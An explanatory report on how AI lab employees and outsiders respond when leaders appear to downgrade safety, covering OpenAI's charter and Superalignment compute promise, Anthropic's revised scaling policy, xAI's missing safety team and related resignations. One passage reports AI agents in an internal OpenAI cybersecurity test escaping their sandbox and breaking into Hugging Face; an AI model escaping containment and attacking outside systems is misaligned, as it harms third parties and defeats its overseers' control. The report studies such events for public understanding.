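# How staff and the public react when AI company leaders signal that safety matters less

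## AI laboratories, their safety promises and the people who react

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their models write, program and answer questions across most subjects, and the newer ones can also work as agents, carrying out a task on their own for hours. Many of the people who build these models think the models could do enormous harm. OpenAI and Anthropic recruited staff and earned a good deal of outside trust by promising to develop AI safely. So when one of their leaders says or does something that seems to put safety below speed, products or competition, some employees resign and some protest, inside the company or in public. Others say nothing and carry on working. Outsiders also react, though they usually know much less than employees do.

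### What the founders promised

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Google owned the leading lab at the time, and OpenAI's founders thought a non-profit could be better trusted with very powerful AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. Backers had committed $1 billion. The announcement was also a pitch to recruits, and the founders wrote that they hoped the goal and the structure were "what matters most to the best in the field".

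MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's website as saying that AI should be spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", and Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the same wording. OpenAI's copy of the announcement now ends that sentence at "as possible", which may be just an edit. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI also removed "safely" from its mission statement, a more important document, when it restructured into a for-profit business.

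OpenAI made a more specific promise in its 2018 Charter. The Charter says OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI declared that its primary duty was to humanity, and it was concerned that a late race to AGI would leave no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would be agreed case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed in the next two years. This is unusually concrete for a corporate promise, although OpenAI apparently left itself to judge which rivals would qualify.

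OpenAI (2019) then announced a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the non-profit, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to spend on computing power and on attracting and keeping staff. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which was 100 times their investment for the first investors. Every employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the cost of some or all of their own financial stake, and a large purple box at the start of the paperwork drew attention to this. Anyone who joined in those years could reasonably think the safety promise was part of the job.

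Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a new set of principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) reported that they omitted the promise to step aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still wrote that the company needed to make safe systems. He also expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. He did not mention the Charter or say whether its promise to step aside still stood.

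Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, which dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Its leaders were Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine more OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. In its first funding announcement, Anthropic (2021) called itself an AI safety and research company, said it would focus on "increasing the safety of AI systems", and invited researchers and engineers to apply.

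A company that fears powerful AI systems has to explain why it builds them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest answer. It argues that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, so researchers without such systems cannot study them. It also says that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the convincing evidence will probably have to come from experiments on them. On this view, anyone who puts safety first must also work at the frontier. Anthropic admitted that research done for safety might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. It planned to publish commitments to go beyond certain levels of capability only if it could meet safety standards. That plan became its Responsible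 Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models grow more capable.

People who accept this argument can work at full speed on frontier AI and regard it as safety work. But the argument holds only if company leaders put safety first even when they have to give something up for it, which is one reason employees pay such close attention to what they say.

### What safety staff do, and what only they can see

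Some safety researchers develop training methods that make a model more honest and less harmful. Others check whether the training worked, for example by trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour before outsiders do (red-teaming) or by studying the mathematics inside it to find out how it reaches its answers (interpretability). This work takes a lot of computing power, which safety teams have to get from the same company that is building the next product. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team on long-term risk, was one of several people who resigned in 2024. Axios quoted his complaint that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

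Outsiders depend on these employees because hardly anyone else can see what they see. A lab may hold a model for months before the public hears of it. Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to customers. It also generally does not publish its research on raising capabilities, to avoid speeding up the field. OpenAI predicted in the Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. These are respectable reasons for secrecy, but they leave the public with only what the company decides to release, while a safety researcher may know which tests a model failed and what managers did about it. Because outsiders cannot inspect the model, they also cannot easily tell whether an employee's warning is well founded or exaggerated.

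Much of the reaction from staff and the public in 2026 stemmed from the year's largest safety incident. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through an internal cybersecurity test escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed the incident that month and called it a "warning shot", according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

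The model mainly responsible for the attack was an unreleased OpenAI research model, so no outsider could have examined it beforehand. Afterwards OpenAI invited two organisations to investigate: METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. This gave them far more access than outsiders normally get. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13. METR estimated that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. It warned that the logs were very large and had missed part of the activity, and that it had used other AI agents to help read them, as Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reported.

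Outside investigators need someone inside the company to explain its records, even when the company has invited them. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story published by KJZZ, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October 2026, for reasons that the two sides dispute, and that one of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

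### What ties employees to a lab

Money is the most easily measured tie between employees and their lab. Labs pay a large part of their staff's compensation in shares or options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price). Employees typically earn these over several years, a process called vesting, and lose whatever has not vested when they leave. OpenAI introduced what it called "startup-like equity" in 2019 to attract people. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. This average can hide very large differences, such as between a famous researcher and a new recruiter.

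The figures for Anthropic come from the papers for its stock market listing in November 2026. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reported that holders of employee options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September. About $73 billion of that had vested. The other $46 billion or so had not, and most of it presumably depended on people staying. Even after vesting, employees other than the founders could sell no more than a tenth of what they held on the first day of trading, and at most a further 35 per cent once the company had reported its results for fiscal 2026. The filing does not break the gains down by person. The workforce had grown from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300, and the early employees, who hold the cheapest options, should gain the most.

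Shares give employees a reason to stay until the shares vest and a reason to avoid saying anything that might lower the price. The reason to stay weakens once employees can sell. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised that question on the day trading began.

Belief in the mission can hold people just as firmly, and at these companies it includes the belief that rivals would be less careful. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported his account: Anthropic's staff understood the risks well, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would behave as responsibly. To someone who thinks this way, resigning gives an advantage to less careful people.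 Coxon was explaining why he had left, so he is not a neutral witness. But Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and was still working there, also named fear of less responsible competitors, along with commercial pressure, as a reason companies keep building.

A safety researcher who accepts Anthropic's argument about large models needs access to them, and few employers outside the frontier labs can offer the models or the computing power. A person who resigns over safety may therefore have to give up safety research. A close team also makes it harder to leave alone, though its members can leave together, as the Amodeis and their colleagues did.

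### Exit, voice and loyalty

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman examined what people do when a firm or an organisation they belong to gets worse. His terms are useful for describing how staff and the public react when AI company leaders signal that safety matters less.

Exit means leaving. A customer whose bank raises its fees can move to another bank without explaining why. Voice means trying to change the organisation through complaints, warnings or collective pressure. For example, parents who dislike a school's new timetable write to the head teacher, and start a petition if that fails. Loyalty is an attachment that makes a dissatisfied member slower to leave. A loyal football supporter renews a season ticket after three bad years, but probably still complains about the team.

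Hirschman was most interested in how exit (leaving), voice (complaining) and loyalty affect one another. The members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses the people who would have complained most effectively. Loyalty can slow this by keeping them long enough to complain. A complaint also carries more weight when managers know that the person could leave.

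Hirschman's scheme fits an AI lab fairly well. Unvested shares make leaving more expensive. Hirschman would have kept this separate from loyalty, since a person can stay for the money without feeling any attachment. Belief in the mission is closer to what he meant by loyalty. Public resignations such as Coxon's combine exit with voice, because the person uses the departure to get a hearing. Silence is the hardest response to interpret, because an employee who says nothing may be satisfied, loyal or afraid of losing a job, and outsiders can't tell which.

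### The audiences outside

Users can leave more easily than anyone else, since they can cancel a subscription and try a competitor's product the same day. But they judge mostly by the product, and a model can work very well for them even when its developer hasn't tested it thoroughly.

Investors want growth, which usually means speed, but they also bear the cost when a release slips or a court case goes badly. Nolan pointed out that if OpenAI and Anthropic listed on the stock market, both would have to disclose their risks to investors in a prospectus, perhaps including existential ones.

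Among outsiders, only lawmakers and other public officials can force a company to act. They often start with what employees and journalists have revealed. They also judge a company's priorities by its accidents. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, he blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development above safety. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

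Researchers at rival labs understand the technical details of a failure better than other outsiders and often face the same problems at work, so they may conclude that something similar could happen at their own company. KJZZ reported that the Hugging Face attack, a failure by OpenAI, contributed to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

The general public has the least information and no contract with the labs to cancel, but it can vote. Most people will never read a lab's safety policy, and they are likely to learn that it exists when someone resigns over it or a company ends up in court.

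## What counts as a signal that safety has lost priority

Very few people see the leaders of a frontier lab weigh safety against a launch date. Everyone else, including most of the lab's staff, has to guess how highly the leaders rank safety from what they say and do elsewhere. A safety signal is a statement or act that people use to make this guess. Some signals suggest that safety ranks high, such as holding back a product for more testing, but the ones that lead to resignations and protests suggest the opposite. Because the definition depends on what people infer, leaders can send a signal by accident, and people can misread one.

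### The forms a signal takes

The most visible signals are statements, such as a post, an interview or a remark at a staff meeting. A leader gives up almost nothing by making them, so they are weak evidence of what a company will do. Employees still take note of them, because lower-level managers tend to act on what the chief executive seems to want.

A leader can also move people, money or computing power away from safety work, or dissolve a safety team. Jan Leike, for example, complained that his team at OpenAI had struggled to get computing power. Such a move is better evidence than a post, since safety researchers can't do much without resources. But companies also reorganise for ordinary administrative reasons, and outsiders often learn only that a team no longer exists.

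A company also signals that safety has lost priority when it weakens its written promises. People outside the company can compare the old and new texts, but it is harder to know how much the old one constrained anyone.

Finally, a leader may have to choose between meeting a deadline and finishing the safety work. That choice is probably the best evidence of their priorities and the hardest for outsiders to get. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date, and had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

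### How employees work out the real priority

In research on industrial accidents, "safety climate" means employees' shared perception of how much safety counts when it conflicts with output. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea in 1980. Almost every factory has a rulebook that puts safety first, so workers learn less from the rulebook than from what their supervisor does when an order is late. If the supervisor lets them remove the guard from a machine to finish on time, they conclude that output comes first, and next time they may remove it without asking.

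Zohar tested whether these perceptions predict injuries in *A group-level model of safety climate* (2000). He surveyed workers in 53 groups at one manufacturing company, asking, among other things, whether their supervisor wanted them to work faster rather than by the rules when pressure built up. Workers in the same group tended to agree, but answers differed between groups. Zohar then recorded minor injuries that needed medical attention over the following five months. Groups that rated their supervisors worse on safety had more injuries, even after he allowed for how risky their work was. The company's official policy could not explain this difference because it was the same for every group.

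Tony Simons, who studies management, uses the term "behavioural integrity" for how well employees think their managers' words match their actions. Employees don't have to like a manager's values to see a match, so a manager who openly puts output first, and acts accordingly, would score well.

*The High Cost of Lost Trust* (Simons, 2002) describes a survey of more than 6,500 employees at 76 Holiday Inn hotels in the United States and Canada. Employees rated, on a five-point scale, how well their managers kept promises and practised what they preached. A score an eighth of a point higher was associated with extra profit worth 2.5 per cent of revenue, or more than $250,000 a year per hotel. This is a correlation, and managers may find it easier to keep their promises when their hotel is already doing well.

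Simons, Hannes Leroy and other colleagues later applied the idea to safety in a 2012 study of 54 nursing teams. When head nurses acted on what they said about safety, their teams gave safety a higher priority and felt freer to admit mistakes. Teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer treatment errors, while teams that felt freer to admit mistakes reported more. So if employees at one lab complain more than employees at another, their lab may have a more serious problem, or they may trust their bosses more.

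None of these people worked at an AI lab. Factory workers can see injuries, but the disasters many AI researchers fear most have not happened, so nobody can check AI staff's perceptions against an accident log. The workers in Zohar's study also saw their supervisor every day, while most people with an opinion about Elon Musk's or Sam Altman's priorities have never met either man. The research gives good reason to take seriously what employees observe at work, but much less reason to trust what a stranger reads into a post.

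### Statements that only resemble a signal

Leaders can disagree with their critics about how large a risk is. Suppose two executives read the same test results, and one thinks a model could help a novice build a biological weapon while the other thinks it could not. The second executive may release the model while caring just as much about safety. It would help to ask what evidence would change that executive's mind, and whether they are looking for it. Avoiding tests that might prove them wrong suggests more than a disagreement about the risk.

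A company may also replace one safety method with another, for example by swapping human reviewers for an automated filter or spreading a central safety team's members among the product teams. Whether this lowers the priority of safety depends on whether the new method does everything the old one did, including the function most easily lost, the power to stop a release.

Sometimes a leader admits that a decision makes things less safe and explains what the company gets in return. Employees then learn something about the company's priorities without having to infer it, and they can argue about whether the trade-off is worth it. The decision may still be a bad one, but Simons's research suggests that an honest admission should damage trust less than a promise the company quietly ignores.

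These distinctions are harder to apply in practice because company leaders often make several of these arguments at once.

### Musk and the missing safety team at xAI

xAI, Musk's AI company, was already in trouble over safety at the start of 2026. In December it had built its image-editing tools into X, the social network Musk also owns, and users began asking its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, cited an estimate by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission all opened investigations.

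Their report also described how xAI had worked before this. Its AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images. Musk was promoting a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. In early December, three senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

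Musk's rocket company SpaceX then acquired xAI, and in February Musk reorganised xAI. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) quoted two former employees anonymously. One said "Safety is a dead org at xAI" and claimed that the company had let the safety team go and kept little review beyond basic filters. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship. A new organisation chart that Musk had posted listed no safety team.

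Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, posted some of these quotations on X without comment, and Musk replied. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Musk said that "everyone's job is safety" and that it was "not some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either, and that they made the safest car and the safest rocket.

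There is a sensible argument against having a separate safety department. Engineers can end up sending it the problems they would rather not think about, and if it cannot stop a launch, it may have little effect. Zohar also found that the behaviour of ordinary supervisors mattered, and a head office department can't supply that. But Musk can't defend the lack of a team by saying that the risk is small. In the podcast that Mowshowitz was reviewing, Musk said he did not expect humans to stay in control of something far more intelligent than they are, and that the best they could do was try to give it the right values.

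Mowshowitz answered that security and quality are also everyone's job, and companies still employ people to work on them full time. He said Musk's examples were wrong too, because Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team and SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. He also disputed that Tesla makes the safest car, but his evidence was weak: four chatbots had named other brands. His best point was that Musk left out what one of the former employees had said, that engineers pushed their changes straight into the live product, for a long time with no human review. If safety had been everyone's job, someone should have been able to say who checked those changes.

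Two anonymous former employees are not much evidence on their own, and both had other complaints, chiefly that xAI was copying its rivals. But Siddiqui and his colleagues had interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and reached similar conclusions, and Musk defended having no safety department rather than denying it. However, Siddiqui's team also reported that xAI had begun recruiting for its safety team after the image scandal. This hiring means xAI has not entirely abandoned safety, though it also makes it odd that Musk called such a department fake.

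It is hard to say what the exchange did to xAI. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, had announced his departure days earlier, but he thanked Musk and promised to remain a friend of the team, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). By mid-March only two of the twelve founders remained, and Musk was saying that xAI "wasn't built right" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*, 2026). Wayt, in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, later counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had left since the acquisition. Many may have left for reasons unrelated to safety. Field noted that the merger had given people with shares more money to start their own companies, and one person who left complained mainly that all the labs were building the same boring thing.

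Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former engineer, sued xAI in June, alleging that it fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that he now runs an AI safety think tank. If the allegations are true, the firing is the sort of decision that Zohar would look at.

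Meanwhile, daily downloads of Grok's app were 72 per cent higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. Jon McNeill, a former Tesla president, told Axios that Musk was pushing boundaries on guardrails where other companies would not compromise (*AI leaders versus Elon Musk*, 2026). By September, Musk was saying that the danger of AI was "very significant at this point" and that people should believe the staff of Anthropic and OpenAI who say their models are dangerous (Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*). These remarks are a signal in the other direction, but they are only words about his competitors' models.

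### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its RSP, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would adopt stricter safeguards before going further. Firstpost quoted its commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when development outran safety measures. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West of the institute, a research group critical of the industry, said Anthropic had promised to stop building its tools if it believed they had outstripped its ability to control them.

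Version 3, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. Instead, Anthropic (2026) listed the precautions it will take whatever its rivals do, and a longer set it thinks the whole industry should take. It will publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals, which it described as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grade its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it will also publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the measures against them. Outside experts will review these reports in some circumstances, but Anthropic said its current models did not yet require this.

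Anthropic explained in some detail why it had changed its mind. It had expected to know when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but often it couldn't tell. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

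Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. Some safeguards for later models might be impossible for a single company to implement. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model from theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have gone against the policy's intention.

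Its executives emphasized competition more when they spoke to the press. One told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and a board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The image is unfortunate, because Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast knowing that he would want to change his mind later.

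The reaction outside Anthropic was less hostile than one might expect. Researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody would follow in practice. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they welcomed the roadmap and the reports but noted that both still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

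Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release a model whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. He still gave the company credit for saying so openly, well before it needed the exception. Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in AI safety discuss such issues, had already accused Anthropic of doing this without saying so. One post, from when Anthropic was about to release Claude 4 Opus in 2025, was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

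People who had worked on the policy also defended the change. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a first-person account on the same forum, listed what the policy's designers had wanted in 2023 and said that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was "not a core goal". Many people had assumed at the time that it was. The account is probably right about what the designers intended, but a new recruit in 2024 would have read the policy without knowing those intentions, and could reasonably have taken the promise to pause at face value. Public defences by senior people also give little idea of how the rest of the staff felt.

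This is partly a change of method. Anthropic argues that the public goals in its roadmap will keep up the internal pressure that the old policy created, and the Risk Reports may well give outsiders more information than they had before. But neither replaces the old pledge. A promise to pause matters most when safety work has failed, and at that point a Risk Report will describe the failure without preventing the release. The change is mostly an openly stated trade-off, because Anthropic gave up a protection and said why.

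The change matters more at Anthropic than it would elsewhere, because a promise of this kind was part of the company's 2023 case for working at the frontier at all. Employees who joined because of that case have lost part of their reason for joining, even if the new policy is more realistic. Supporters of the change can fairly reply that a promise Anthropic would have broken under pressure was never worth much.

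### Altman and the relaxing of ChatGPT

On 14 October 2025 Altman announced on X that OpenAI would loosen ChatGPT's restrictions. OpenAI had tightened them after reports that some users had become delusional or suicidal while talking to the chatbot, and after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" because it had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues". He added that users would soon be able to have ChatGPT act like a friend, and that adults who had verified their age would be able to get erotica from December.

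The erotica drew nearly all the attention. Altman defended it the next day, saying that adults should be free to make their own choices and that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He said the company would keep its protections for teenagers and still treat users in a mental health crisis differently.

Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, replied in the New York Times two weeks later. He had no objection in principle to erotica for adults, but he objected to the claim that OpenAI had dealt with the mental health problems, because Altman had offered no evidence for it and Adler thought people deserved more than the company's word. OpenAI had just published estimates that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indications of suicidal planning. With about 800 million weekly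 users, that comes to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Adler welcomed the figures but pointed out that OpenAI had given none for earlier months, so nobody could tell whether things had improved.

Whether Altman's post signaled a lower priority for safety seems to depend on whether its factual claim was true. If it was, he was removing a precaution that most users no longer needed, which would not lower the priority of safety. If the claim was false or premature, he was putting growth ahead of vulnerable users while telling them that the problem was under control. Readers could not tell which from the post, and only OpenAI had the data.

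OpenAI postponed its planned December launch of erotica to the first quarter of 2026, then delayed it again, saying that it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. In March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. Critics may have had some influence, but OpenAI attributed the delay to product priorities, so it is difficult to credit Adler with the result.

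### OpenAI dissolves its Mission Alignment team

In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had broken up its seven-person mission alignment team and moved the members to other parts of the company. Altman had announced the team in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its head. Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist" after the team was broken up.

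OpenAI confirmed the transfers and described them as routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. Achiam said in his new job he would support OpenAI's mission by studying how the world will change, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*.

Whether any of this matters depends on what the team did, and press reports differed on that. In *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a TechCrunch report, Ropek (2026) cited OpenAI's description of a team that worked on making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But Ftrain, a website that linked to the same article, quoted a different opening, which said the team's purpose was to communicate the company's mission to the public and to employees. TechCrunch seems to have changed its wording at some point. Data Phoenix combined the two descriptions, reporting that the team explained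 the mission and also had to check that OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with it.

The team's name added to the confusion, because "alignment" usually means the technical work of making an AI system do what its developers intend. Readers who see that OpenAI has disbanded an alignment team will naturally assume it did that work. If the team of seven mostly explained the mission, disbanding it was a small loss to safety, if it was one at all. But if its members could also object when OpenAI departed from its mission, someone else needs to be able to do so now, and calling the change a routine reorganisation does not settle who that is.

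The critics' case is based largely on OpenAI's history. The company had already dissolved the long-term risk team that Leike helped to lead, and people who remembered this were unlikely to give it the benefit of the doubt. Their suspicion was reasonable, but it means they were reacting partly to events in 2024 rather than 2026.

### Zuckerberg and Huang reject a slowdown

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia rejected an industry slowdown. This is the closest of the cases here to an open disagreement. But someone can oppose a collective slowdown and still spend heavily on making their own systems safe. They may think the danger is exaggerated or doubt that competitors would keep an agreement.

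Both men also have an obvious interest in opposing a slowdown. Nvidia sells the chips that labs use to train their models, so slower development could cost it a great deal of money, and Meta is trying to catch up with the leading labs. Those interests are a reason to examine their arguments carefully, but they don't prove the arguments wrong. Amodei had interests too. Legum called his proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own development. If he is right, an executive who calls for a slowdown and one who rejects it might be running their companies in much the same way.

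Employees are better placed to judge this than the public. Meta's staff would know whether a failed test had ever delayed a launch, and their view of Zuckerberg's priorities should depend much more on that than on his opinion of Amodei's essay. Most of Nvidia's staff, however, work on chips and see little of how the labs test their models.

### Questions to ask about a new statement

Someone who reads the next alarming post or leaked memo could start with these:

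- Had the leader or the company promised something different before, and did people join or invest because of it?
- Has anything changed apart from the words, such as the number of safety staff, their computing power or a step in the review of new models?
- If a safeguard has gone, what does its job now, and can the replacement stop a release?
- Does the leader think the risk is small, or accept that it is large and go ahead anyway?
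- Has the company published evidence that an outsider could check?
- What happened the last time a safety test threatened a deadline?
- Who is making the accusation, and how much could they see?

For xAI, most of the evidence suggests that safety lost priority. The safety team was tiny and then absent from the organisation chart, and Musk accepted that the risk was large but did not name anything that had taken over the team's work. The main doubt is whether the later recruitment changed anything.

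The questions also show that Anthropic gave up a real promise. They don't show whether its models are less safe as a result, because that depends on whether it would have kept the promise. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic may already have been relying on its own judgement of what was reasonable, in which case the new policy only describes existing practice. It would be a good test if Anthropic admitted to a serious gap in a future Risk Report, because readers could then see whether it released the model anyway.

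It is unclear whether Altman's post signals that safety has lost priority, because there are no figures from before and after OpenAI's changes. Judging the Mission Alignment case would require someone from the team to explain what the team had the power to do. Zuckerberg's and Huang's opposition to an industry-wide slowdown does not show what either would do about a dangerous product of his own.

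## Resignations and what they show

A person who resigns from a frontier lab over safety has seen what outsiders cannot, and usually gives up money and sometimes their research by leaving. That makes a resignation more convincing than a critical post by someone with nothing to lose, and much more convincing than a chief executive's assurance.

People leave jobs for many reasons, and in Silicon Valley they leave often, as CNN noted in February 2026 when several AI researchers resigned within days of each other. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage described his six years at the company as "pretty long by OpenAI standards", though he added that it had grown a lot in that time. A departure is evidence of a problem only if it would have been less likely without the problem. If a team of thirty loses five people in a normal year, outsiders learn almost nothing from one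 more resignation unless the person explains it.

The reason a person gives for resigning may also be incomplete. Someone who is worried about safety, tired of their manager and holding a good offer from a competitor will probably mention safety first. A new job at a rival gives the person a reason to criticise the old employer, but it can also be consistent with the complaint, because a researcher who thinks one lab is careless would naturally look for a more careful one.

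Many of these people are also rich. When David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quoted a commenter who wanted everyone leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they held and how much they had cashed out. Someone on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, remarked that Robinson had made enough money in AI to say what he liked about it. Asking for disclosure seems fair, since leaving costs less once the shares have vested. But a rich person's complaint can still be true, and someone who no longer needs the company's money has less reason to flatter it.

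Contracts can limit what departing staff say. Kahn (May 2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement under which they could lose even their vested shares if they criticised the company. Under such terms, a warm farewell message or silence is poor evidence that the person was happy. A specific complaint is more informative, particularly if other people can confirm it.

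### OpenAI promises a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that nobody knew how to do this. Existing methods rely on people to judge a model's behaviour, and people will not be able to judge the work of something far more intelligent than they are. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then use a very large amount of computing power to run it on the problem. To check their methods, the researchers would deliberately train some models to misbehave and see whether their tests detected it.

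Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the team, and they gave themselves four years. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that period. It also used the announcement to invite machine learning experts to switch to alignment. The computing power must have been a large part of the attraction, because the plan could not work without it. Leike wrote at the time that 20 per cent was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

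The promise was vaguer than it looked. It covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. OpenAI dedicated the 20 per cent to aligning superintelligence and called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, so it could arguably have counted work by other teams. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever explained to the team how to calculate the amount. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and nearly everything in the final year.

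Kahn spoke to six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said the team never received close to 20 per cent. It got much less through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, managers routinely refused. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team still published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held up its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions.

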